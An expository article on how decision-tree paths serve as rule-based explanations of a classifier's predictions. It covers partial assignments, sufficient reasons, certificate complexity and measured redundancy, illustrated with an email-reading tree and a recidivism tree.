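# Decision-tree path rules as explanations of a classifier's predictions

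## What is a decision tree, and how does one of its paths become a rule?

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests, each on a single feature. Statisticians and computer scientists have built these trees from data since the 1970s, and they are still common in medicine and other fields where someone may have to justify a decision. Anyone who can see the tree can follow an input from the first test to the last and write its path as a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this class." Researchers have long treated that rule as the natural explanation of the tree's prediction.

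A *feature* is a property of the input that the model can use, such as the length of an email, and the feature's *domain* is the set of values it can take. A domain can be categorical (long or short) or ordered (an age in years). An *instance* is one input, with a value for every feature. The *feature space* is the set of all possible instances; with m features whose domains are D₁ to Dₘ, it is the product D₁ × … × Dₘ. A *classifier* is a function, usually written κ, that gives every instance in this space, including those nobody has observed, one *class* from a fixed list.

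A decision tree computes such a function with nodes and branches. Each *internal node* tests one feature, and the branches leaving it divide up that feature's possible values. A *leaf* has no branches leaving it and carries a class. Classification starts at the root, the topmost node, and at each node follows the branch that matches the instance until it reaches a leaf. The route from the root to one leaf is a *path*, so a tree has as many paths as leaves. Each branch on a path contributes a *condition*, a restriction on one feature's value, such as "length is short" or "age is at most 25". Papers with a background in logic call a condition a "literal". Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, write every condition as xᵢ ∈ S, where xᵢ is the value of feature i and S is the set of values that the branch admits. The same notation works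 for categories and numerical thresholds.

### The email tree

A decision tree small enough to check by hand predicts whether a person reads or skips an email from its length (long or short), its thread (new or follow-up) and its author (known or unknown). The tree comes from the section *Learning Decision Trees* of Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, and Izza and colleagues adapted it as their first running example. The textbook's data, printed under *Supervised Learning*, concern articles on a discussion board, but the example works just as well with emails.

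```
Length
├─ long ──────► skips
└─ short ─► Thread
            ├─ new ────────► reads
            └─ follow-up ─► Author
                            ├─ unknown ─► skips
                            └─ known ───► reads
```

An email reaches a leaf only if it satisfies every condition on the way there. The word that joins the conditions is therefore "and", and each leaf yields one *path rule*, which some authors call the direct reason for the prediction. In symbols, if a path ends in class c, then for every instance x in the feature space,

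[all conditions xᵢ ∈ S on the path hold for x] → κ(x) = c.

The email tree has four leaves, so it has four path rules. The three features have two values each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations, few enough to count how many match each rule.

| Path rule | Possible emails (of 8) | Training examples (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| If length is long, predict skips | 4 | 7 |
| If length is short and thread is new, predict reads | 2 | 7 |
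| If length is short and thread is follow-up and author is unknown, predict skips | 1 | 2 |
| If length is short and thread is follow-up and author is known, predict reads | 1 | 2 |

The counts 4, 2, 1 and 1 add up to eight, and no email matches two rules. The last column shows how many of the textbook's eighteen training examples match each rule, and the proportions are quite different. For example, short emails that start a thread make up a quarter of the eight possible kinds but well over a third of the training examples. The training data has no long email that starts a new thread and comes from an unknown author, but the tree still predicts "skips" for that kind because it is long.

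Programmers often write the same tree as a nested if-then-else, as Poole and Mackworth do in their second edition, under *Basic Models for Supervised Learning*. If the email is long, return "skips"; else if the thread is new, return "reads"; and so on. The second line doesn't hold as a rule by itself, because its "else" means that the email must also be short. Without that condition, the rule would predict "reads" for a long email in a new thread, which the tree classifies as "skips". A path rule states the condition explicitly, so it holds by itself and the order of the four rules makes no difference.

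### When a path tests the same feature twice

No path in the email tree tests a feature more than once. With numerical features repetition is common, since a tree can split a range at one threshold and split what remains at another further down. Izza and colleagues discuss such a tree, adapted from a published one for a recidivism data set. Its features are the number of prior offences (0 to 38), age (18 to 96) and whether the person committed juvenile crimes. Consider someone aged 25 with two priors and no juvenile crimes. The path for this person has four conditions, in this order:

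- priors at most 3
- age at most 25
- no juvenile crimes
- priors at least 2

The first and last of these restrict the same feature, and a value has to satisfy both. The values that do are the ones the two sets share:

{0, 1, 2, 3} ∩ {2, 3, …, 38} = {2, 3}.

The rule then predicts yes if priors is 2 or 3, age is at most 25, and there are no juvenile crimes. In general, Izza and colleagues define combining conditions on the same feature as intersecting all the sets that a path assigns to it. If a path limits age to at most 40 and then to at most 25, only the limit of 25 remains. A lower and an upper limit give an interval.

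Merging shortens the rule without changing who satisfies it. Whether a condition could be dropped entirely is a separate question. The merged rule is also more informative than a list of the person's own values, such as "priors is 2 and age is 25". "Priors is 2 or 3 and age is at most 25" covers a region of the feature space, and the tree makes the same prediction for everyone in that region who has no juvenile crimes.

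### Two assumptions about the tree

The neat count of eight emails depends on two properties that a reader would probably take for granted. Izza and colleagues state them as explicit assumptions:

1. Every instance follows exactly one path.
2. No path contradicts itself, so at least one instance follows each path.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, split the first into two requirements, that each instance matches at least one path and that it matches at most one. They note that work on decision trees often leaves all of this implicit.

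The first property holds if the branches at every node cover all the values of the tested feature without overlapping, because an instance then has exactly one way to go at each node and can end in only one leaf. *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (2025) derives the unique path from this partitioning. The partitioning also means that two path rules can never apply to the same email. Any two paths start at the root and split at some node, where their rules take incompatible conditions on the tested feature. For instance, the two rules for short follow-ups split at the author test.

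Partitioning does not guarantee the second property. Suppose someone added another test of length below "follow-up" in the email tree. No email could reach the new test's "long" branch, because that branch is below a "short" branch. The corresponding rule would begin "if length is short and length is long". Since nothing satisfies this condition, the rule is logically true whatever class it predicts, but it is also useless.

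Both assumptions fail in some published trees. Izza and colleagues point to self-contradictory paths in a tree from MediBoost, a tool for dividing patients into groups, and in a tree from a 2019 paper by Hu, Rudin and Seltzer on optimal sparse decision trees. A well-known textbook, *Pattern Classification* by Duda, Hart and Stork, has a tree with dead ends, where some instances match none of its paths. Dead ends are the more serious defect because they leave part of the feature space with no prediction and no rule to explain one. A self-contradictory path affects no prediction, and a simple procedure can find and delete all such paths in time proportional to the size of the tree, provided the domains have a fixed size.

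### Where the tree comes from

A learning algorithm usually builds the tree from the top down, choosing at each node the test that best separates the classes among the training examples that reach it. Poole and Mackworth show how the first test is chosen in *Searching for a Good Decision Tree*. The person read nine of the eighteen items and skipped nine, so the uncertainty about the class is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. Splitting on author leaves it at 1 bit, because the person read half of the items from known authors and half of those from unknown ones. Splitting on thread lowers it to 0.85 bits. Splitting on length lowers it to about 0.42 bits, because the person skipped all seven long items and read nine of the eleven short ones. The algorithm therefore puts length at the root and repeats the procedure inside each branch. Author doesn't reduce the uncertainty as a first test,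 but it separates the last four examples perfectly once the tree has isolated the short follow-ups.

The algorithm may stop before every leaf is pure because a leaf would hold too few examples, the tree has reached a maximum depth, or a further split would gain too little. Many methods grow a large tree and then prune it so that it does not reproduce chance patterns in the training data. Sometimes no test can separate the classes, as when two examples have the same value for every feature but belong to different classes. When a leaf holds training examples of several classes, the tree normally returns the most frequent class, or a probability for each. Poole and Mackworth's second tree for the same data stops after the length test. Its leaf for short items holds nine "reads" and two "skips", which gives "reads" a probability of 0.82.

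If that leaf returns the majority class, its path rule is "if length is short, predict reads". This rule is always true of the tree, which predicts "reads" for every short email, but the prediction was wrong about the person for two of the eleven short emails in the training data. A path rule describes what the classifier does, and we can only find out how often the classifier is right by checking its predictions against data.

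Choosing one test at a time does not guarantee the best tree overall. Finding an optimal tree is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. CART, the influential tree-building method that Leo Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984, relied on rules of thumb for splitting and pruning. Rudin (2025) reports in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that newer algorithms find accurate trees with few leaves in seconds or minutes, even for large data sets. Path rules are constructed the same way in either case, because they depend only on the finished tree.

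Breiman (2001) also gave the most quoted verdict on how readable trees are, writing in *Statistical Modeling* that "On interpretability, trees rate an A+." Breiman gave them a B for prediction. Forests, which combine the votes of many trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Rudin objects to the B, arguing that Breiman was grading CART rather than decision trees in general. Breiman supported the A+ with an anecdote. In the late 1970s, after studying delays in criminal cases, Breiman showed a large tree to an assembly of Colorado judges. One of its splits singled out District N, where cases took longer. On the way out, Breiman overheard one judge tell another that he had always known District N was dragging its feet. The judge had understood the split, but he had also inferred a cause, and the tree contained no information about why cases in District N took longer.

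Later writers gave a more definite reason for this favorable view of trees, which is that their paths are short. A tree may have dozens of features available, but a single path tests only a handful of them. Izza and colleagues accept brevity as the standard but argue that trees often fail to meet it, because a path can include conditions that the prediction does not need.

### One prediction or the whole model

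Breiman's judges were looking at an entire tree, but someone who wants to know why the model predicted "reads" for one email needs only the rule for that email's path. If the email is short, starts a new thread and comes from a known author, the rule is "length is short and thread is new". This is a *local* explanation, meaning that it explains a single prediction. *ReasonX* (2026) calls this kind of rule a "factual rule". It comes only from the path the instance followed, not from other paths that might lead to the same class.

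The email tree does have another such path, which predicts "reads" for short follow-ups from known authors. A *global* description has to include every path. For this tree, it would say that the prediction is "reads" exactly when the email is short and new, or when it is short, a follow-up and from a known author. The local rule is only an "if", so it doesn't tell us the prediction for an email that fails to satisfy it, such as a short follow-up. The global description is an "if and only if", so it gives the prediction for every email. With two classes, the rules for one are enough, because every email that matches none of them belongs to the other.

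The global description also grows faster than the local explanation as the tree gets deeper. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 leaves, so its global description has 1,024 rules, or fewer if it covers only one class. The local explanation of any one prediction has at most ten conditions.

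## Why can the features a path never tests be left undefined?

Every email has values for three features: length, thread and author. The shortest rule in the email tree, "if length is long, predict skips", tests only length, and it holds for every long email regardless of thread and author. Proving this requires a notation for emails with some features left undefined.

### Partial assignments and completions

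Izza and colleagues code the email tree in zeros and ones. Length is 0 for long and 1 for short, thread is 0 for new and 1 for follow-up, and author is 0 for unknown and 1 for known. The class is 0 for "skips" and 1 for "reads". The tuple (0, 0, 1) represents a long email that starts a new thread and comes from a known author.

A *partial assignment* is a tuple that may also contain the symbol ⊥, which marks a feature as undefined. With n binary features it is an element of {0, 1, ⊥}ⁿ. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *ExplAIner*, use the name "partial instance" for the same object. An instance is the special case with no ⊥ in it. Three features allow 3³ = 27 partial assignments, and eight of them are instances. Each path in the email tree gives one partial assignment, with the tested values filled in and ⊥ everywhere else:

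- long: (0, ⊥, ⊥)
- short, new: (1, 0, ⊥)
- short, follow-up, unknown author: (1, 1, 0)
- short, follow-up, known author: (1, 1, 1)

A partial assignment e′ *subsumes* another, e, written e ⊆ e′, if it has the same value as e wherever e has a value. For example, (1, 0) subsumes (1, ⊥), but (0, 0) does not. A *completion* of e is an instance that subsumes e, obtained by replacing every ⊥ in e with a value. The set of all completions of e is comp(e). If e has k undefined features, all binary, it has 2ᵏ completions.

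With larger domains, the number of ways to fill in the undefined features is the product of their domain sizes. In the recidivism tree, anyone with more than three prior offences reaches a "yes" leaf after a single test. Age has 79 possible values and juvenile crimes has two, so there are 158 ways to fill in these features for each number of priors. A tuple of single values can't express a condition such as "more than three priors", but the set notation xᵢ ∈ S can. In this notation, an undefined feature is one whose set S is its whole domain.

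The same partial assignment can be used to ask different questions about the inputs it covers. Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, imagine a bank whose model accepts or rejects loan applications based on seven yes-or-no features. The tuple (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0, 1, ⊥) represents a married applicant without children, and its five undefined features give it 2⁵ = 32 completions. They query whether the model accepts at least one of these, and it does. A path rule, by contrast, requires every completion to receive the same class.

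### Why every completion reaches the same leaf

Let e be the partial assignment of any path from the root r₁ to a leaf of class c, and let z be any completion of e.

1. Like every instance, z starts at the root, which is on the path.
2. Suppose z has reached some internal node rⱼ on the path, and this node tests feature i. Because the path tests i, e has a value for i, and z has the same value.
3. Exactly one branch leaving rⱼ admits that value, and it is the branch the path takes. So z moves to the next node on the path, rⱼ₊₁.
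4. Steps 2 and 3 apply again at each node until z arrives at the path's leaf. Therefore κ(z) = c.

In symbols, the result is

for every z ∈ comp(e), κ(z) = c.

For the "long" path, this amounts to

for every (x₁, x₂, x₃) ∈ {0, 1}³, x₁ = 0 → κ(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 0.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) express this in *On Explaining Decision Trees* by saying that each path *entails* its prediction, meaning that the conditions on the path are enough to fix the class. The same proof works for numerical conditions if you replace "the same value" in step 2 with "a value in the set S".

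Features outside the path can stay undefined because no step uses their values. They may appear elsewhere in the tree, but z never reaches the nodes that test them. Conversely, an instance that fails one of the path's conditions leaves the path at that node and can't return, because a tree has no branches that lead back. The completions of e are therefore exactly the instances that end in the path's leaf.

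The partial assignment (0, ⊥, ⊥) has two undefined features and four completions. The last column shows the number of matching training examples in Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*.

| Completion | Email | Features tested | Prediction | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | long, new, unknown author | length | skips | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | long, new, known author | length | skips | 3 |
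| (0, 1, 0) | long, follow-up, unknown author | length | skips | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | long, follow-up, known author | length | skips | 3 |

A partial assignment that does not come from a path can leave the class undetermined. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) extends a tree T to partial assignments by defining T(y) as the share of y's completions that T assigns to class 1. For a path's partial assignment, this share is always 0 or 1. For (0, ⊥, ⊥), it is 0. For (1, ⊥, ⊥), a short email with nothing else fixed, it is 3/4, because the tree predicts "skips" for a short follow-up from an unknown author and "reads" for the other three completions.

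### What the absence of a feature does not mean

If a rule omits a feature, that feature doesn't affect the prediction for instances that satisfy the rule, but it may affect the prediction for others. The "long" rule omits author, yet author decides the prediction for every short follow-up: (1, 1, 0) gives "skips" and (1, 1, 1) gives "reads".

A claim about the whole model needs a different concept. Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues (2023), in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, define a *determinant feature set* as a set of features whose values determine the class of every input, whatever the other features are. For the email tree, the only such set contains all three features. Length is needed because (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) differ only in length and receive different classes. Thread is needed because (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) differ only in thread and receive different classes,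 and author is needed because the two short follow-ups differ only in author and receive different classes. The tree as a whole therefore needs all three features, even though one feature is enough to determine the class of half the possible emails.

The proof also applies to anything else the leaf contains, such as a probability, because all completions reach the same leaf. In Poole and Mackworth's length-only tree, all four kinds of short email therefore get the same probability of 0.82 for "reads". But in the training examples, the person read all nine short emails that started a thread or came from a known author, and skipped both short follow-ups from unknown authors.

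A path rule also doesn't establish that the predicted class is correct. *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of explanation that can. It is a set of training examples chosen so that every classifier in some family that makes at most b mistakes on the set gives the new input the same label. That label is correct if the family contains the true rule and at most b training examples are wrong. For example, suppose the family consists of classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line, and the data contain no errors. If a new point lies inside a triangle of three positive examples, no line can put the point on the negative side while keeping all three examples on the positive side, so the examples prove that the point is positive. A path rule needs neither assumption, because it describes only the tree.

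Causal readings of the rule can also go wrong. Filling in an undefined feature changes one entry in the tree's input while the path's conditions stay fixed, but in the world, changing that feature may also change the features the path tests. If strangers tend to write this person long emails and colleagues tend to write short ones, then a different author would often mean a different length, and the "long" rule would no longer apply. The rule also doesn't show that length itself puts the person off.

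### Three meanings of "undefined"

In a path rule, ⊥ means that the feature can take any value without changing the prediction, as long as the conditions on the path hold. The email still has a thread and an author even though the rule marks both as ⊥, and the reader of the rule may know what they are.

In a data table, an undefined value usually means that the feature has a particular value that nobody recorded. The literature's wording makes this easy to confuse with a feature that a path rule leaves undefined. Arenas and colleagues describe completion as replacing "unknown values", and *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) introduces a partial assignment as "partial knowledge" of an input. *Query Complexity with Unknowns* (2024) avoids the problem by using two symbols, u for an input value that is unknown and * for a position that may hold anything. In the email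 tree, a short follow-up with a blank author field would be (1, 1, u). The two possible authors lead to different classes, so the output is u as well. The tuple (1, 1, *) doesn't guarantee that output, because the star also allows a known author, for which the output is "reads", so the explanation has to include the blank. For a long email, a blank author field makes no difference. How a tree should classify inputs with missing values is a separate question, and trees with identical predictions can differ on it.

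In the email tree, "author is unknown" means that the person doesn't know the author. It is an ordinary value, coded 0, rather than ⊥ or missing data.

Finally, a feature may not apply. If the data included the number of hours since the previous message in the thread, an email that starts a thread would have no such number to record. An instance must have a value for every feature, so whoever designs the data has to add a value such as "none" to the domain. "None" can then appear in completions like any other value, including in impossible ones such as a follow-up with no previous message.

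### Sufficient partial assignments and certificates

The definition of a completion doesn't mention trees, so the property proved above makes sense for any classifier. A partial assignment e is *sufficient* if all its completions receive the same class. When e also agrees with a particular instance, it explains that instance's prediction, and Izza and colleagues call it a *weak abductive explanation*. They write it as a set X of features together with the instance's values vᵢ:

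for every x in the feature space, [xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X] → κ(x) = c.

"Weak" means that some of the features in X may be unnecessary. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues call the same thing a "sufficient reason", whereas other authors reserve that name for the case where every condition is necessary. Barceló and colleagues give the example of a journal that uses software to reject submissions. An editor explains that a paper had more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that the software would have rejected any such paper regardless of its content. The paper's author can understand this explanation without knowing what kind of model the journal uses.

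A complete instance is trivially sufficient for its own class, because its only completion is itself. Adding values to a sufficient partial assignment keeps it sufficient, because the new completions are a subset of the old ones. The tuple with ⊥ in every position is sufficient only if the classifier gives every input the same class. Of the email tree's 27 partial assignments, 16 are sufficient. Four of these are the tree's paths, ten are paths with extra values filled in, and each of the other two omits a condition that one of the paths contains. A path can therefore include conditions that are unnecessary for its prediction.

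Complexity theorists call sufficient partial assignments *certificates*. They study Boolean functions, which map n bits to one bit, and usually write * where Arenas and colleagues write ⊥. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (Kayal, Laplante and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate for an input as a partial assignment of its variables such that every completion gives the same function value. Someone who knows the function can therefore be sure of the output from the certificate alone.

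The eight possible emails can be pictured as the corners of a cube, with one direction for each feature. The "long" path covers one face, whose four corners all have the class "skips". The path for short emails in new threads covers an edge, and each of the other two paths covers a single corner. In n dimensions, a certificate is a smaller cube inside the large one, and the function is constant on the smaller cube.

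A function can have short certificates even if no one has built a decision tree for it. Kayal and colleagues use the example of the Tribes function, which divides its input bits into blocks and outputs 1 if every block contains at least one 1. With ten blocks of ten bits, the input has 100 bits. If the output is 0, some block contains only zeros, and its ten bits are a certificate. If the output is 1, a single 1 from each block is enough, so the certificate again has ten bits. In both cases the other 90 bits can take any value.

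Kayal and colleagues also describe certification as a task, which gives another way to see why a path suffices. Given a known input z, the task is to accept an input x if it equals z and reject it if the function gives it a different value from z. Inputs that differ from z but have the same value may be accepted or rejected. A decision tree does this by applying its tests to x, accepting x if every answer matches z's and rejecting it otherwise. If z is a long email, the tree tests only the length of x. The procedure accepts z and rejects every email that the tree predicts the person will read, since those are all short. The certificate is therefore z's answer to this one test.

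It follows that if a tree of depth d (the number of tests on its longest path) computes a function f, then every input has a certificate with at most d values. In symbols, C(f) ≤ D(f). D(f) is the smallest depth of any tree that computes f, and C(f), the *certificate complexity*, is the largest number of values in any input's smallest certificate.

### Sufficient assignments without a search

For most models, one has to search for a sufficient partial assignment and then check that it is sufficient. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) point out in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* that if nothing is known about a model's structure, even the check may require running the model on every completion. With thirty undefined binary features, there are more than a billion completions.

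Knowing the model's structure can make the check much easier. A perceptron multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. To check a partial assignment, one can give each undefined feature the value that pushes the sum furthest towards the other class. If the class stays the same, no completion can change it. In a tree, one can follow both branches wherever the tested feature is undefined, then compare the classes of all the leaves reached. Barceló and colleagues proved that the check takes polynomial time for both kinds of model. They also proved that it is coNP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. One completion with a different class refutes a proposed explanation of a neural network's prediction, but no known method can efficiently rule out such a completion in every case.

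So other models also allow a quick check, but trees have the advantage of needing no search for a sufficient partial assignment, because classifying an instance already produces one. A perceptron uses every feature with a nonzero weight each time it computes its sum, so running it on an instance does not single out a smaller sufficient group of features, although one may exist. Blanc and colleagues draw the same contrast between trees, which use only one path for each input, and polynomials, where every term contributes to the value for every input.

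Binary decision diagrams share this advantage. Like trees, they classify by a sequence of tests, but their branches can merge. Each instance still follows a single path, and the four steps of the proof still hold if no path tests a feature twice. Only the converse fails, because an instance that leaves a path in a diagram may reach the same leaf by another route.

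## Does a path contain conditions the prediction does not need?

The email tree predicts "reads" for a short follow-up from a known author, and the path rule is "if length is short, thread is follow-up and author is known, predict reads". The prediction does not need the thread condition. Leaving thread undefined turns the partial assignment (1, 1, 1) into (1, ⊥, 1), which has two completions, the original email and a short email from a known author that starts a new thread. The tree predicts "reads" for the new-thread email too, at the thread test. The rule "if length is short and author is known, predict reads" therefore has no exceptions, and it covers two of the eight possible emails, while the path rule covers one.

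The rule needs both remaining conditions. Without the length condition it would also cover long emails from known authors, and without the author condition it would also cover short follow-ups from strangers. The tree predicts "skips" for both groups.

In the path for short follow-ups from unknown authors, the unnecessary condition is length. Every long email gets "skips", so a follow-up from an unknown author gets "skips" at any length, and (⊥, 1, 0) is sufficient. Two of the tree's four paths therefore contain a condition the prediction does not need.

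### Redundant conditions and sufficient reasons

A condition on a path is *redundant* if the remaining conditions still guarantee the class. A *sufficient reason* is a sufficient partial assignment with no redundant condition left in it. If X is the set of features it fixes, then

X is sufficient, and for every i in X, X without i is not sufficient.

To check whether X contains features the prediction does not need, it is enough to try removing one feature at a time. Adding values never undoes sufficiency, so if a smaller part of X were sufficient, X with some single feature removed would be sufficient too.

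*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) distinguishes two ways a condition in a set of rules can be redundant. A condition is *locally* redundant if the rest of its own rule implies it, and merging repeated tests removes such conditions from a path rule. It is *globally* redundant if dropping it makes the rule cover new instances, but other rules already give all of those instances the same class. In the first example, the thread condition is globally redundant because dropping it adds only one email, which already falls under "if length is short and thread is new, predict reads". A reader who sees only one path can't detect global redundancy, since it depends on the rest of the tree.

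The idea of a sufficient reason comes from work on classifiers that are much harder to read than trees. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) studied models that compute the probability of a class and compare it with a threshold. They converted each model into a decision diagram with the same outputs, then asked which features, once fixed, keep the decision the same however the others change. They called the answer a *prime-implicant explanation*, or PI-explanation. In logic, an implicant of a formula is a conjunction of conditions that guarantees the formula is true, and it is *prime* if dropping any condition removes the guarantee.

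*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) adopted the name "sufficient reason". Its example is a classifier that admits college applicants who passed the entrance exam and meet at least one of three other criteria: having applied before, a high grade average or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. His admission has two sufficient reasons, "passed the exam and applied before" and "passed the exam and has work experience". "Passed the exam and has high grades" is also a prime implicant of the classifier, but it is not a reason for Greg's admission because it isn't true of him.

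Darwiche and Hirth proved that every decision has at least one sufficient reason. This follows because the complete instance is sufficient for its own class, and dropping its conditions one by one until no more can be dropped leaves a sufficient reason. Starting from a path instead gives a sufficient reason made up only of conditions on that path. Izza and colleagues, who call sufficient reasons abductive explanations, define a redundant path as one that is not itself a sufficient reason.

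A numerical condition can be too strict even when the prediction needs its feature. In the recidivism tree, the merged rule for the 25-year-old with two priors was "priors is 2 or 3, age is at most 25, and no juvenile crimes". The last condition is redundant, because the tree also predicts "yes" for people of that age with at most three priors who did commit juvenile crimes. The other two features are needed, but Izza and colleagues point out that the condition on priors is stricter than necessary. Anyone with more than three priors also gets "yes", so "priors is at least 2 and age is at most 25" would be enough. Their definition doesn't count this as redundancy, because it only considers dropping whole features. Measurements based on that definition therefore miss some of the unnecessary detail in numerical rules.

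### Where the redundancy comes from

The thread test is redundant in one rule, but it appears on that path because the tree needs it to classify other emails. All three features affect the classification, so no tree could compute it with fewer than the three tests used here.

One common kind of redundant condition is easy to spot in a drawing of a tree. Suppose a path ends in class c and passes a test whose other branch goes straight to a leaf that also has class c. The condition from that test is redundant, because an instance that satisfies all the other conditions reaches the test and gets class c on either branch. In the email tree, the path to the second "reads" passes the "new" branch, which ends in "reads", and the path to the second "skips" passes the "long" branch, which ends in "skips".

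Redundant conditions are hard to avoid when there are only two classes. In a tree of yes-or-no tests where no path tests a feature twice, one branch of a test may end in a leaf of class c while the other leads to more tests. If those further tests serve any purpose, both classes must occur below them, so some path there also ends in c. The earlier condition is redundant on that path, because the prediction would be c whichever way the earlier test went. A two-class tree of this kind can therefore avoid redundancy only if every test with a leaf on one branch also has a leaf on the other. A tree fails this requirement if any test settles some cases and sends the rest on to more tests, though the ability to settle cases early is much of the appeal of decision trees.

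A path can also have redundant conditions without the pattern. In 2020, Izza and colleagues gave the example of a tree for the function "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)". The tree tests x₁ first and has further tests on both branches. For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the path tests all four features, although x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1 are enough to determine the prediction.

Izza and colleagues show how many unnecessary conditions a path can contain, using the function "x₁ or x₂ or … or xₘ", which is 1 if at least one of its m inputs is 1. They consider any tree that computes this function correctly and never tests a feature whose value the path has already fixed.

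1. The tree has to test some feature first. If its value is 1, the output is 1 and the branch ends in a leaf.
2. If its value is 0, the output depends on the remaining m − 1 features, and the problem is the same "or" function with one feature fewer.
3. The same choice repeats until one feature is left. The tree is therefore a single chain of m tests, whatever order they come in.
4. The last leaf with output 1 has a path of m conditions: m − 1 features are 0 and the final one is 1. The final condition alone guarantees the output.

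So for every m there is a function for which even the smallest correct tree has a path with m − 1 redundant conditions. But the proof concerns the worst path, which few inputs follow. With ten features there are 1,024 possible inputs. Half of them leave the chain at the first test, so their path has one condition, which is not redundant. Only one input follows the path with nine redundant conditions. The average over all inputs is about one redundant condition.

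### When is a tree free of redundancy?

Izza and colleagues prove that a tree has no redundant paths exactly when the conditions on each path form a prime implicant of "the class is c", where c is the class of the path's leaf. This result follows almost directly from the definitions. It implies that a tree without redundancy must divide the whole feature space among prime implicants that do not overlap, because no two path rules can apply to the same instance.

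The email classification can't be divided up in this way. A short email in a new thread from an unknown author has only one sufficient reason, "short and new", and a short follow-up from a known author has only "short and known". A tree without redundancy would need both as path rules, but both apply to a short email in a new thread from a known author, which can follow only one path. So every tree that makes these predictions has at least one redundant path, whatever order it tests the features in.

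Izza and colleagues conclude that trees without redundancy are extremely unlikely in practice. They support this by comparing which functions different rule languages can express, but do not estimate how often such functions arise from real data.

A path with no redundant conditions can still be long. For example, a classifier might output 1 if an odd number of its m features have the value 1. Changing any single feature changes the class, so each prediction needs all m conditions. Every path in a tree for this function therefore has m conditions, the maximum possible, and none of them is redundant.

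A classical result in complexity theory limits how far the longest path and the sufficient reasons can drift apart. *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (2022) defines a certificate size for each class. C₁(f) is the largest number of values that any input with output 1 needs in its smallest certificate, and C₀(f) is the same for output 0. If D(f) is again the smallest depth of any tree that computes f, then

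D(f) ≤ C₀(f) · C₁(f).

*Complexity Measures on the Symmetric Group and Beyond* (2020) proves a more general version, with an extra factor that equals 1 for ordinary yes-or-no features. The proof builds the tree in rounds. Each round picks a certificate for output 1 that agrees with the answers so far and tests all of its features. Every certificate for output 1 conflicts with every certificate for output 0 on some feature, since otherwise one input could satisfy both. So if the input's true output is 0, each round tests at least one new feature from the input's certificate for 0. After C₀(f) rounds, either all of that certificate's features have been tested or the output is 1. Each round needs at most C₁(f) tests, so the total is at most C₀(f) · C₁(f).

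Both certificate sizes are 2 for the email tree, so the bound is 4, and the actual depth is 3. In general, if every prediction has a sufficient reason with at most k conditions, then some tree has no path longer than k². The Tribes function with ten blocks of ten bits reaches this limit. Every input has a certificate of ten bits, but any tree for the function has a path with 100 tests. On one such path, the last bit tested in each block is 1 and all the others are 0, so the output is undetermined until the final test. The ten bits that are 1 are enough to determine the output, so the other 90 conditions are redundant. Learning algorithms don't look for the shallowest tree, so their paths can exceed the bound.

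### How much redundancy do real trees have?

Izza and colleagues measured redundancy in trees from two learning programs. They limited the first, the optimal-tree package from the company Interpretable AI (IAI), to a depth of six. They ran the second, Incremental Tree Induction (ITI), with pruning but without that limit. The data sets came from public repositories and averaged 31 features and about 6,000 instances. They checked every path for redundancy, then extracted one sufficient reason from each redundant path and counted the conditions it left out.

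On average, 32.1% of the paths in IAI trees and 46.9% of those in ITI trees were redundant. These paths covered 20.1% of the feature space in the IAI trees and 37.7% in the ITI trees. The figures varied widely between data sets, as this selection from the 2020 results shows.

| Data set | Program | Depth | Redundant paths | Feature space they cover | Average share of redundant conditions on those paths |
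|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | IAI | 6 | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| Adult | ITI | 17 | 75% | 91% | 22% |
| Car | IAI | 6 | 86% | 89% | 45% |
| Car | ITI | 11 | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Spect | IAI | 6 | 60% | 51% | 35% |
| Spect | ITI | 6 | 87% | 98% | 65% |
| Pendigits | IAI | 6 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Pendigits | ITI | 38 | 25% | 86% | 11% |
| Letter | IAI | 6 | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Letter | ITI | 46 | 6% | 7% | 9% |

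The selection uses the 2020 paper because the 2022 paper repeats the IAI table under the heading for ITI, in both the journal version and the preprint. The number of data sets is also uncertain. The 2020 paper gives 80 and the 2022 paper gives 67, although the averages are identical.

Redundancy is lowest for Letter and Pendigits, which have many classes (26 letters and ten digits). The number of classes probably contributes to this, because a condition is redundant only if the alternatives lead to the same class, which happens less often when there are many classes.

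The problem looks fairly mild for IAI trees. Across the data sets that had redundant paths, the average share of unnecessary conditions on those paths ranged from 17% to 45%. No path has more than six tests, so a reader would typically see one or two unnecessary conditions. The range for ITI trees was wider, from 9% to 65%.

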